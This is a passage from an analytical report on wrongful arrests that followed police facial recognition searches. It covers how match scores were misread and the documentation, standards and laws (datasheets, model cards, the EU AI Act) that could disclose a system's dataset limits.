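A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search. The amended complaint doesn't name the database, but the original, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), tied the search more firmly to FACES, which the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for agencies across Florida. In 2022, FACES held over 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driving-licence photographs. Even at a false match rate (FMR) of one in ten million, searching that many images for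 someone who isn't in the database would return about four false matches on average.

The investigator recorded the result in his notes as "a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon". According to the complaint, the sergeant didn't tell the investigator how many candidates the search had returned, what the other scores were, or that the probe image was poor. He repeated the 93% figure in his application for an arrest warrant. Neither the investigator nor the judge could have worked out from that figure how often a stranger would score as high with a picture like that.

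The investigator phoned Dillon on the day he received the result. Dillon recalls the investigator saying he was convinced that Dillon was the man in the video. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager had already told the investigator that the suspect was a regular customer. Licence-plate readers in the county hadn't recorded either of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident or the day before or after. The suspect seems to have ordered online or through an app, which could have left account or payment records, but the complaint alleges that police never asked for them.

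The plate search was weak evidence, because Dillon could have travelled in another car. The manager's remark was much stronger evidence, because someone who lives 300 miles away is very unlikely to be a regular. The remark should have greatly reduced the prior odds that Dillon was the suspect, whatever his score. The complaint alleges that the warrant application left out the phone call, the plate search, the suspect's regular visits and the distance to Dillon's home.

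The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to comment because of the lawsuit, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026). Before the lawsuit, Sheriff T.K. Waters said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a facial recognition hit as probable cause, Biometric Update reported.

### Jalil Richardson and the "85% match"

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from someone he met in a supermarket car park, then learned that it was stolen. Detectives ran surveillance footage from the car park through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. He spent 33 days in jail there and another 53 in Florida, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, after his lawyer produced timesheets showing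 that he was at work in North Carolina during the sale.

Richardson's wife told Action News Jax that an officer gave the 85% score as the reason for the charge. The State Attorney's Office said probable cause came from the 85% match and two eyewitness identifications. The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that facial recognition had decided the arrest, because the software had only suggested a possible suspect. The buyer and his brother, who had each spent about half an hour with the seller, then separately picked Richardson from photo line-ups.

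In the same statement to Action News Jax, the sheriff's office called the similarity score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are" and said that image quality and the angle of the face can change it. A detective could easily take "probability rating" to mean that there was an 85% chance that Richardson was the seller, though the office didn't say that. When the station asked what percentage was high enough to pursue a lead, the office said it was working on an answer.

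### Why a witness may repeat the software's mistake

In a photo line-up, police place the suspect's picture among fillers, pictures of people they know to be innocent. An innocent suspect named in an anonymous tip might look nothing like the culprit, so a witness who remembers the culprit would have little reason to choose him. A face search, however, selects people because they look like the culprit. Officers then choose fillers who resemble the suspect the search produced, so even if he is innocent, he usually looks more like the culprit than the fillers do.

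In a hypothetical example, witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the line-up, and pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time when police found him through a tip. An identification then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 86%. If police instead found the innocent suspect through a face search, he probably looks like the culprit, and witnesses might pick him 50% of the time. The ratio is then only 1.2, and the probability of guilt rises to 55%. A detective who gives the second identification the same weight as the first would overestimate its strength by a factor of five.

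A second witness adds less evidence than one might expect, because both witnesses see the same lookalike. Richardson's wife also said the other men in the line-up didn't resemble him, which would have made his picture stand out even more.

The ACLU argues that a witness who picks the algorithm's candidate merely repeats its error. This is slightly overstated, since a witness may remember something the camera missed and reject the candidate. But in these cases, witnesses who had good opportunities to see the culprit still made mistakes. The two brothers had plenty of time to look at the car's seller. The McDonald's manager had seen the suspect several times, and she wrote that she was 100% sure he was Dillon. She identified him more than two months after the incident, when an officer showed her six photographs one at a time and then all together.

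According to the ACLU, a witness picked the innocent candidate from a photo line-up in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests it knew of. Timesheets, bank records and phone locations are better checks than a line-up because they don't depend on what the person looks like.

### Arrests with no reported score

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee resident, spent more than five months in custody over a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. MPR News (2026) reported that police in neighbouring West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, had searched with fake identity documents that suspects used. Their software came from Clearview AI, which has a database of billions of photographs from the internet. In a CNN report on KEYT's website, West Fargo police said the software had identified a potential suspect "with similar features to Angela Lipps". For almost any face, a database that large is likely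 to contain someone else with similar features.

A Fargo detective wrote in court documents that Lipps seemed to match the suspect's facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land. Nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. Her lawyer later presented bank records showing she was making purchases in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

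Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted mistakes in the investigation. He said senior officers hadn't known about West Fargo's system and wouldn't have allowed its use. West Fargo police said they hadn't forwarded any charges. Fargo then issued a temporary directive, and Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists its five requirements. Only criminal investigators may use the technology, a commander must approve each case and track submissions, and searches must go through state or federal bodies, not another department's system. None of the five sets a standard for image quality or specifies what detectives must check before an arrest.

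In Kimberlee Williams's case, the source of the match is even less clear. Someone on an email list called Crimedex ran the search, according to the ACLU of Georgia. The detective investigating the bank fraud, in Maryland, compared a photograph of the suspect with an old picture of Williams and decided they showed the same woman. According to StateScoop, the ACLU says he didn't disclose the facial recognition search when he applied for a warrant. If so, the judge had no way of knowing that software had selected Williams for her resemblance to the suspect.

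Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, according to the ACLU (2026). She had convictions for writing bad cheques, which may have made her seem a plausible suspect. Stewart and Kukucka found in an experiment that a criminal record can bias people's choices in this way. After Williams was arrested, an officer told her, "It's very obvious it's you," according to The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026). She spent six months in jail. Montgomery County prosecutors dropped their charges in October 2021, but she still faced charges in two other counties because of the same misidentification.

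In a similar British case, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton in January 2026 for a £3,000 burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police had matched footage of the burglar with Choudhury's picture in the Police National Database, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. He spent almost ten hours in custody. Two months earlier, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

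Choudhury said that the burglar looked noticeably younger than him and shared little with him except curly hair. Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, writes that police had taken the database picture more than four years before the burglary, after an earlier wrongful arrest. The old picture may therefore have looked more like the burglar than Choudhury did by 2026. People of Color in Tech (2026) reported that Thames Valley Police, in reply, said a human visual assessment was also a deciding factor. An officer who compared the footage only with the old picture could have made the same mistake as the software.

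In tests by the National Physical Laboratory, the algorithm behind this search produced more false positives for Asian volunteers than for White volunteers at some thresholds. A single arrest can't show whether that difference caused it.

### A correct match to an innocent man

In another Jacksonville case, the software matched the face correctly, but police still arrested the wrong man. An undercover officer was posing as a 13-year-old girl on the dating app Skout, and a man trying to arrange a meeting sent two photographs. The sheriff's office searched the Pinellas database with them and arrested the man it returned, a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager. The offender had copied the photographs from the assistant manager's Facebook page, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

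The match was correct, so a sharper probe image, a stricter threshold or a well-calibrated probability wouldn't have protected him. Police had identified the person in the photographs but not the sender. Records of who controlled the account might have shown who sent them.

After the man posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his two young children. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) puts his financial loss at $45,000. Prosecutors didn't add the lead officer to their list of police with doubtful credibility. Their spokesperson told Webster-Bass that the list is generally for offences such as dishonesty, not for mistakes (*She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, 2026).

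Richardson's case might have involved a similar problem. The seller of the stolen car used a fake Georgia identity card, and press reports don't specify whose face was on it. The sheriff's office says the search used surveillance footage, which suggests that the software matched a lookalike to Richardson. But if the card carried Richardson's photograph and detectives searched with that, the match was correct and the mistake was concluding that he was the seller. The buyer might then also have picked Richardson from the line-up because he remembered the photograph on the card.

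### Which precautions would have helped

Three kinds of failure contributed to these arrests: police used unsuitable images, read too much into a score or a resemblance, and didn't check whether the suspect could have committed the crime. The next table gives a rough judgement of whether a precaution against each failure would have prevented the arrest.

| Person arrested | Refusing poor probes | Explaining what the score means | Checking where the person was |
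|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon | Probably | Possibly | Probably |
| Jalil Richardson | Unclear | Possibly | Yes |
| Angela Lipps | Unclear | No score reported | Yes |
| Kimberlee Williams | Unclear | No score reported | Probably |
| Alvi Choudhury | Unclear | No score reported | Probably |
| Man whose photographs were stolen | No | No | Probably not, as messages can come from anywhere |

The quality of the probe image matters even if a better investigation could have caught the error later. A basic check would have helped in most of these cases, which supports the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's view that wrongful arrests reflect "a people problem", and Biometric Update also blames the police rather than the technology. But without a face search, detectives in Jacksonville Beach would have had no reason to suspect a crabber in Fort Myers. In St. Louis, police arrested Christopher Gatlin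 after searching with a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that nobody could expect a reliable identification from such an image, and that police had no corroborating evidence either.

Wrongful arrests are also more likely to come to light when police had good evidence of innocence available, so the known cases exaggerate how often they had it. Dillon lived 300 miles away, Richardson had timesheets and Lipps had bank records. Someone who lives near the crime scene and was home alone may never be able to prove that the match was false.

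Whether a facial recognition match was correct can remain in dispute, as it did in Willie Allen Lynch's case. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives searched the facial recognition system FACES with a poor photograph of a man who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine. According to the ACLU's complaint, the algorithm assigned the result low confidence, but an analyst still told officers that Lynch was the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false but couldn't obtain enough information before his trial to challenge it.

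### How many wrongful arrests there have been

By July 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States since 2019 that followed incorrect facial recognition results. Its complaint names 14 of the people, and the ACLU of Georgia's list adds Jason Killinger, whom police arrested in Reno, Nevada, in 2023. The total is at least 16 if it includes the Jacksonville man with the stolen photographs, whom police arrested after a correct match and whose story came out in September 2026. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) gives a figure of more than two dozen, possibly because it uses a broader definition.

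These counts are probably too low. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost five years to become public, and Gatlin's took more than three, so other arrests from 2025 and 2026 may still be unknown. Some people may never learn that facial recognition led police to them, particularly if the warrant application doesn't mention it.

To calculate an error rate from this count, we would need to know how many searches all US police forces ran, or how many arrests followed a search. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Action News Jax that most of the people wrongly arrested were people of colour and that Black people were the largest group. This pattern is serious, but we can't tell from the list alone how much of it comes from the algorithms, the make-up of police galleries or the choice of whom to search for and arrest. To find out, police would need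 to record every face search that led to an arrest, keep the probe image and the full candidate list, and follow each case to its outcome.

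## What developers, standards and laws disclose about data

An investigator who receives "a 93% match" could judge it better with a document showing how the software performs on images like the probe. In 2018, researchers proposed two standard formats for such documents, one for datasets and one for trained models. Some face recognition vendors now publish similar documents, and European law will eventually require them.

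### Datasheets and model cards

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that creators supply a datasheet with every dataset, as makers of electronic components do to list each part's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The paper lists dozens of questions for creators to answer about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what people should use it for, and how they will distribute and maintain it.

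Several of the questions concern dataset shift. Creators should explain whether their data are a sample from a larger set and, if so, how they checked that the sample is representative. They should also describe known errors, give the share of each subgroup they have identified, and list any tasks the data should not be used for. One of the two worked examples is Labeled Faces in the Wild, whose creators had already documented it well and warned against using it to approve commercial products.

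A datasheet isn't enough to identify dataset shift, because it describes one dataset and shift is a difference between two. A police force that reads a datasheet for the test images would still have to write a similar description of its own probes and gallery. The datasheet questions also don't cover whether the same people appear in other collections, although Dai and colleagues found that such overlap can hide most of a network's misses. Gebru and colleagues don't offer datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains, so a buyer still has to trust the creators or check the data.

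In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a one- or two-page record for each trained model. Its nine sections cover the model's details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, test results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The factors include groups of people, the camera and the surroundings, so a card for a face detector might report results by lens type and lighting. Under the proposal, developers would also state their decision threshold and why they chose it, and a digital card would ideally have a slider that shows error rates at other thresholds.

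The section on intended use includes out-of-scope uses, which the developers didn't design the model for but someone might easily try. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is a note that a classifier works only on black-and-white images. For the evaluation data, developers should name the datasets, explain why they chose them and describe any filtering, such as dropping images without a detectable face. The data should cover difficult cases as well as typical ones. A model for a workplace, for example, might also need testing on children and elderly people. Outsiders should be able to obtain the data and check the results, which they can't do with NIST's secret test images.

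One of the example cards shows that even a conscientious developer can easily miss dataset shift. It describes a smile detector that the researchers trained on one part of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and tested on another. Error rates were between 4% and 14%. The detector is intended mainly for fun applications for younger audiences, but the test data are pictures of public figures, and the card gives no results for ordinary people's snapshots. The card does list some missing information, including skin type, camera details and lighting. A reader who knew what to look for could notice the mismatch between the test data and the intended use, but couldn't tell how large its effect was.

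Researchers have since proposed documents that focus on tests. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that datasheets don't bring together the conditions and results of a model's different evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds separate views for different kinds of reader. Both projects cover general-purpose AI models, but separate views would also suit face recognition, because a procurement officer comparing products needs different facts from an operator looking at one blurred probe.

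### What two vendors publish

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes a "service card", *Rekognition face matching*, for the face comparison in Rekognition. The card covers the version current on October 30, 2024. Microsoft publishes two documents about its Face service. *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy* deals with thresholds and images, and the *Transparency Note* covers definitions and permitted uses.

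| Subject | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Training sources | Not named; "large training datasets" | Not named |
| Evaluation images | High-quality, well lit, no blur or occlusion; source not named | One unnamed dataset for the threshold table |
| Image limits | No faces too blurry for a human to recognise | Detects faces from 36 × 36 pixels; recommends 200 × 200, with 100 between the eyes |
| Thresholds | Examples of 95 for identity checks and 80 for media | Default of 0.5, with false positive rates from 0.1 to 0.9 |
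| Error rates by group | Lowest rates among six groups | None; tools for customers to measure their own |

The AWS figures come from iBeta, an accredited testing laboratory, which divided its images into six groups by skin tone and gender. At a threshold of 95, every group had a true match rate of at least 99.97185% and a true non-match rate of at least 99.99988%, so the worst group had a false match rate (FMR) of about 1.2 in a million. That is a good result for checking one claimed identity, but if the same rate applied to every comparison in a search of a million faces, about 70% of non-mated searches would give a false match, according to the gallery formula. The card doesn't give the number of people tested or any error rates at the threshold of 80.

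AWS acknowledges that these results guarantee little. In the card, it compares two hypothetical customers, one checking people with smartphone selfies and the other with a doorway camera that takes darker, blurrier pictures. Their error rates will probably differ even if both use the service perfectly. AWS advises customers to collect representative pairs of their own images, label them, try different thresholds, and test again if the images or the service change. This advice is sound, and it leaves customers to measure dataset shift themselves.

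The image limits are harder to apply, because whether a human could recognise a blurry face depends on whether they know the person. Acquaintances can do so from much worse pictures than strangers can. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* gives a rule of thumb that a face should measure at least 5% of the image's shorter side, which is 24 pixels in a 640 by 480 frame. Pangelinan and colleagues' research system missed two-thirds of enrolled people when the probes were reduced to 18 by 18 pixels, so a face can satisfy the rule and still be a very poor probe.

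Microsoft gives more useful information about thresholds. In its table, each increase of 0.1 divides the false positive rate by ten, from one in ten at 0.1 to one in a billion at 0.9. If $\tau$ is the threshold and the rates are per comparison, then

$$\mathrm{FMR}(\tau)=10^{-10\tau}.$$

Microsoft's default threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a false match rate of one in 100,000, so searching a million faces for someone who isn't among them would return about ten strangers on average. Microsoft also warns that a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that two faces match.

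But the rates in the table are "theoretical", and Microsoft cautions that real ones may vary. They apply to a model called recognition_03, although the same page advises customers to use the latest models and recommends recognition_04 for people wearing masks. There is no equivalent table for missed matches, so customers can't see how much a higher threshold would increase them. Microsoft does disclose that it hasn't tested the service heavily on people under 18 or over 65, which schools and care homes can take into account when considering the product.

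Published advice about thresholds can also change quickly. After the ACLU's search for members of Congress in 2018, an Amazon spokesperson said that the default of 80% was acceptable for photos of hot dogs, chairs and animals, but that police should use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). An Amazon manager then recommended 99%. *About Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, also lists an Amazon blog post, written with a police client, that used a threshold of 85%. Error rates measured on police images at each threshold would have made the disagreement easy to settle.

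Amazon bars police from using face comparison in criminal investigations, and Microsoft bars US police from using its service at all. Their documents are therefore weak evidence of what vendors that sell to the police, such as NEC and Idemia, tell their customers. In Britain, the most informative public evidence about police algorithms has come from the National Physical Laboratory, not from vendors.

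### International standards

ISO/IEC 19795 is the international series of standards for testing biometric systems and reporting the results. Part 1 defines technology evaluations, which use stored images; scenario evaluations, which use volunteers in a mock-up; and operational evaluations, which test the live system. When a vendor names the kind of test it used, a buyer can judge much better how far the result might apply to their own setting. Part 10, published in 2024, covers measuring differences in performance between demographic groups.

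ISO/IEC 29794-5, a standard on face image quality, defines an overall quality score from 0 to 100 and separate measures for properties such as sharpness, lighting and head pose. A tester could apply these measures to its evaluation images and a police force could apply them to its own probes, and the two could compare the distributions. The comparison would reveal some dataset shift before anyone ran a search, but not all of it, because two collections with the same quality scores can contain people of different ages.

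The testing standards don't set a maximum error rate, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Buyers also need to check which standard a vendor cites. Microsoft reports that its service conforms to ISO/IEC 30107-3, which iBeta confirmed. That standard covers detecting attempts to fool the system, such as holding up a printed photograph, so conforming to it is not evidence about false matches between strangers.

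### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classes remote biometric identification, which includes police searches of a gallery, as high-risk. Systems that only verify a claimed identity are outside that category. According to the law firm CMS's summary of Article 10, developers of high-risk systems will have to meet quality criteria for their training, validation and testing data. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Developers must also take account of the particular setting in which customers will use the system, which is close to a legal duty to consider dataset shift.

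Developers must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* adds that the instructions must include known circumstances that could create risks, the system's performance for specific groups, and information about the training, validation and testing data. But developers must report group performance and describe the data only "when appropriate", which a vendor could interpret narrowly. The instructions go to the customer, so the public may never see them.

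Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses overconfidence by requiring developers to supply the system in a way that lets its overseers understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this verification requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. A waiver could therefore remove the safeguard from the searches where a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest.

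The value of a second reviewer depends on how "separately" is applied in practice. Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the system's operator to be one of the two reviewers and accepts automatic log entries as a record. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, people working without any label accepted 19% of non-mated pairs and 70% of mated ones. If two such people judged independently and both had to accept a pair, they would accept 3.6% of non-mated pairs but only 49% of mated ones. The real reduction in false matches would be smaller because a close lookalike tends to fool both reviewers, and smaller still if the second reviewer knows the first one's answer.

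The Act will also prohibit decisions with an adverse legal effect that rest solely on the system's output in a retrospective police search. The Florida arrests would probably have satisfied even this rule, since witnesses had also picked the algorithm's candidate from a line-up.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on July 27. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The next table shows the position in December 2026. Its dates come from the official text on EUR-Lex and, for the bans, the European Commission's *AI Act*.

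| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | February 2025 |
| Ban, with exceptions, on real-time remote identification by police in public places | February 2025 |
| Duties on data, instructions, accuracy and oversight for remote biometric identification | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for systems that public authorities were already using | August 2, 2030 |

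A system already on the market before December 2027 otherwise comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly. A European police force that buys a product next year could therefore use it until August 2030 without receiving the instructions the Act describes. The Act doesn't bind British or American forces, though they could ask a vendor for any documents it prepares for European customers.

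### Laws that require a test score

Some laws make a test result a condition of use. A 2022 Virginia law allows police to use only algorithms that have achieved at least 98% true positives in a NIST test, on one or more datasets relevant to the application, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The EU's Entry/Exit System rules limit both missed matches and false matches. A 2020 Washington State law instead requires agencies to test a face recognition service in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

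Gerchick and Cagle (2024), in *When it Comes to Facial Recognition*, argue against relying on test scores. Both work for the ACLU, which wants a moratorium on the use of facial recognition by US law enforcement and immigration agencies. They point out that a testing laboratory doesn't have the gallery a particular police force will search and can't reproduce the full range of poor images officers submit. NIST's test can also count a search as successful if the right person is anywhere among the returned candidates, but an officer may pick someone else from the list.

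Their other objection is that a true positive rate doesn't measure false positives. In NIST's tests, one NEC algorithm had a true positive rate above 98% in some searches, but its false positive rate for Black men was more than three times the rate for White men at various thresholds. At a threshold of 0.7, the British police algorithm would comfortably meet a 98% rule, even though a third of its searches for people who weren't in the database returned a candidate.

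The choice of dataset can also determine whether an algorithm passes. Idemia's 2026 algorithm would pass a 98% rule with mugshots as probes but fail it with kiosk or profile photographs. Virginia requires a relevant dataset, which helps, but NIST's main search tests include no set of doorbell or CCTV stills, so officials must decide which available dataset is close enough.

A minimum score still has some use because it cheaply excludes weak algorithms before a police force spends money on a local test. A rule that specifies both error rates on a named set of images is also hard to satisfy by lowering the threshold. But passing can't establish that an algorithm works on a force's own images, and officials who treat the pass as approval may be less inclined to check. Washington's rule covers the right quantity, but the reliability of a local test depends on how well the agency knows who is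 in the pictures. Gerchick and Cagle wouldn't accept either solution, because they also object to the surveillance that a perfectly accurate system would allow, which better test data can't address.

### Whether people complete and read the documents

Developers often leave out what the original proposals asked for. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compared public model cards with the 2018 template and found a substantial gap. The researchers then built a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in the sections while they write code, and it improved the documentation in a laboratory study. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Developers usually described the training but were much less likely to complete the sections on evaluation and limitations, which someone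 worried about dataset shift would need most.

Gebru and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they tried out their questions at two large US technology companies. Product teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions grouped in their own section, so the researchers moved those questions into the sections on each stage of the work. They concluded that creators will probably write datasheets only if doing so fits their existing routines.

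There is less evidence on how readers use this documentation. In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while working with a deliberately problematic dataset, and gave 11 of them a datasheet. Those 11 opened it, and they raised ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads then rose moderately. This may mean that people trusted the models more, which isn't necessarily what a good account of a model's limits should achieve.

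Neither study involved police officers, procurement staff or face searches. Engineers reading a datasheet have time to think about the data, but an operator reviewing a candidate list may never see the vendor's documents. A document that begins with a high benchmark score could increase overconfidence, as a high stated accuracy did in Kokje and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same candidates with different descriptions of the test images, but none of the experiments on candidate lists did so.

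### Why developers withhold data

Privacy is a much stronger reason to withhold face images than to withhold a description of them, since anyone who downloads the images can try to identify the people in them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers who can't release details of their training data should at least give the distribution of groups within it. Developers could also report the distribution of image size, camera type and year without naming anyone. Small groups need some care, because a count of two or three people in an unusual category might identify them.

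Privacy also makes it harder to measure error rates by group. Testers need to know each person's ethnicity or age, which many datasets don't record and which the law may restrict. The EU has relaxed one of these restrictions. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), developers and users of AI systems in general may now process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias if it is strictly necessary. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems could. This may help a police force in the EU that wants to test a product on its own images.

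Trade secrets are the second reason. A company may have spent years assembling its training images, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that it may keep them confidential. One of their example cards, for software that detects abusive comments, lists its training data as proprietary. But a buyer doesn't need the images to learn whether they inflated a test score. The vendor could check its training data against a benchmark, as Dai and colleagues did for WebFace42M, and report the share of the benchmark's subjects it found in that data. An independent laboratory could run the check under a confidentiality agreement if buyers didn't trust the vendor.

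Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal risk. On their lawyers' advice, they replaced questions that explicitly asked whether a dataset complied with regulations with questions about the underlying facts, such as whether the people in the data knew about the collection and consented to it. For a face dataset scraped from the web, the honest answer is usually no, and a claimant could use it in court. The developer therefore has a good reason to leave the question unanswered. A confidential audit offers only partial protection, because a court might order the developer to hand over the results.

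## What a statement of dataset limits should contain

Vendors' documents mostly leave customers to find out how the software performs on their own images. *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (Ho, Black and colleagues, 2020) proposes a protocol for doing so. The paper followed a half-day online workshop that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence held in May 2020. Participants included staff from Amazon, NEC, NIST and the ACLU.

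### The Stanford protocol

The protocol separates two reasons why a product may do worse in use than in tests: domain shift, or dataset shift, and institutional shift. Institutional shift is a difference in how people interpret and use the output, and it can occur even when the images are identical. For example, two police forces could get very different results from the same software and stills if one follows the vendor's recommended threshold and the other sets none.

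Vendors would ideally publish all their training and test images so that customers could judge domain shift. Ho and colleagues accept that privacy or intellectual property may rule this out, and suggest a large random sample instead. To stop vendors from choosing the sample themselves, they propose that a vendor first publish a hash of every image, a code calculated from the file that reveals nothing about the picture. The customer then picks hashes at random, and the vendor has to show the matching images. A sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the share of blurred images to within about three percentage points.

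The vendor can't swap in a better picture later, because the new picture would have a different hash. But the vendor could leave images off the list from the start. Two different photographs of the same person also have different hashes, so comparing hashes wouldn't detect most of the overlap between training and test identities.

The protocol also suggests that vendors calculate a statistical distance between their images and the customer's. Ho and colleagues caution that more research is needed on how useful such measures are, and a distance doesn't translate into an error rate. To estimate the error rate, customers need to test the product on their own images. Vendors would let them upload and label pictures, and customers would set some labelled pictures aside for a final test and decide beforehand what results are good enough. Otherwise, a police force that has already paid for a product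 may be tempted to accept whatever it scores.

One test isn't enough, because both the images and the software change. Ho and colleagues suggest that buyers require vendors, as a condition of purchase, to publish release notes whenever they change the model, its training data or its settings. The notes would give results by demographic group and image quality, and customers might then need to certify the product again. Ho and colleagues suspect that this approach may not work for off-the-shelf software, and that vendors may have to provide a continuing service instead.

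For institutional shift, Ho and colleagues recommend randomised tests of the people who use the results. An agency could hide from some reviewers that software had selected a candidate, and see whether the others accept more matches. It could also shuffle the confidence scores to see whether reviewers follow them, or leave some decisions to the old method for comparison. They prefer these small tests to comparing arrests or convictions, which may rise because people rely too much on the software.

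Stewart and Kukucka's experiment in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* was much like the shuffled-score test, but with members of the public. The random scores changed how similar the faces looked to them but not whom they accused. Police shouldn't shuffle scores in live cases, where a mistake could lead to an arrest, but they could mix old cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work. A force would need about 740 decisions on non-mated pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Howard and colleagues' experiment, where the label "same person" raised false acceptances from 19% to 25%. That would be feasible for a national service but not for a small force.

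### The dissent

The white paper ends with a "Concurring and Dissenting View", in which Ho and colleagues describe an objection raised when they circulated the draft. The section begins with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police handcuffed in front of his wife and two children in January 2020 after a false match with footage from a shop. Those who raised the objection argue that questions about performance distract from the main issue, which is that the technology harms people, especially in vulnerable communities, and that governments should ban police from using it.

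The rest of the white paper contains a partial reply. If a product doesn't work, that may be reason enough not to use it, whatever one thinks of surveillance. People can also agree more easily on how to measure accuracy than on privacy or state power. But Ho and colleagues concede that higher accuracy makes the worries about surveillance worse. Their Stanford HAI policy brief, *Domain Shift and Emerging Questions in Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), supports a moratorium on government and police adoption until a testing framework exists. This is closer to the dissent, though a moratorium that ends once products pass a test is still very different from a ban. The version that Ho and colleagues published in the Denver Law Review in 2021 has no section for the dissent.

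Brookings' *How regulators can get facial recognition technology right* has since turned the two kinds of shift into advice for regulators, while Gerchick and Cagle have repeated the dissent's main point that facial recognition would be dangerous even if it were perfectly accurate.

The dissent is right that no test can settle whether police should have this technology. But some police forces already use it, and a statement of limits is for people who have to decide how much weight to give a match, such as a judge reviewing a warrant application.

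### The fields

The statement needs a part from the vendor for each version of the product and a part from the agency for each place or purpose it uses the product for. *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild*, a 2020 proposal for a US federal office to regulate the technology, similarly separates a product's intended use from individual deployments. The next table lists eleven fields and the error each should prevent.

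| Field | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Source and date of the training data | Assuming that the network learned from faces and cameras like the user's |
| Share of test identities also in the training data | Mistaking good results on familiar people for good results on strangers |
| Test images by type, quality, age and demographic group | Applying results from portraits to camera stills, or an average to a group with far more errors |
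| Number of people and independent comparisons | Concluding from a small test that errors are rare |
| Gallery size, in the test and in use | Expecting as few false positives from a large gallery as from a small one |
| Threshold, with both error rates and their uncertainty | Choosing a product for one low error rate when the other is high |
| Conditions nobody has tested | Assuming that the product works wherever the document mentions no problem |
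| What the score means | Reading a similarity score as the probability of a match |
| Expected share of searches for people who aren't in the gallery | Trusting a match equally whether most such people are enrolled or few are |
| Permitted actions | Treating a lead as grounds for arrest |
| Events that require a new test | Relying on results for a system that has since changed |

If the vendor hasn't checked something, such as overlap with the training data, the field should state that instead of staying blank.

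A statement of dataset limits should give the image quality for each group as well as the number of test images. The Federation of American Scientists describes a collection called BUPT-Balancedface, whose builders included equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces. Other researchers later found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the pictures, so a difference in error rates between groups could come partly from the size of the faces.

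The number of searches also overstates the evidence if each person appears several times. If a test uses $k$ people with $m$ pictures each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same person's pictures, the searches are worth about

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

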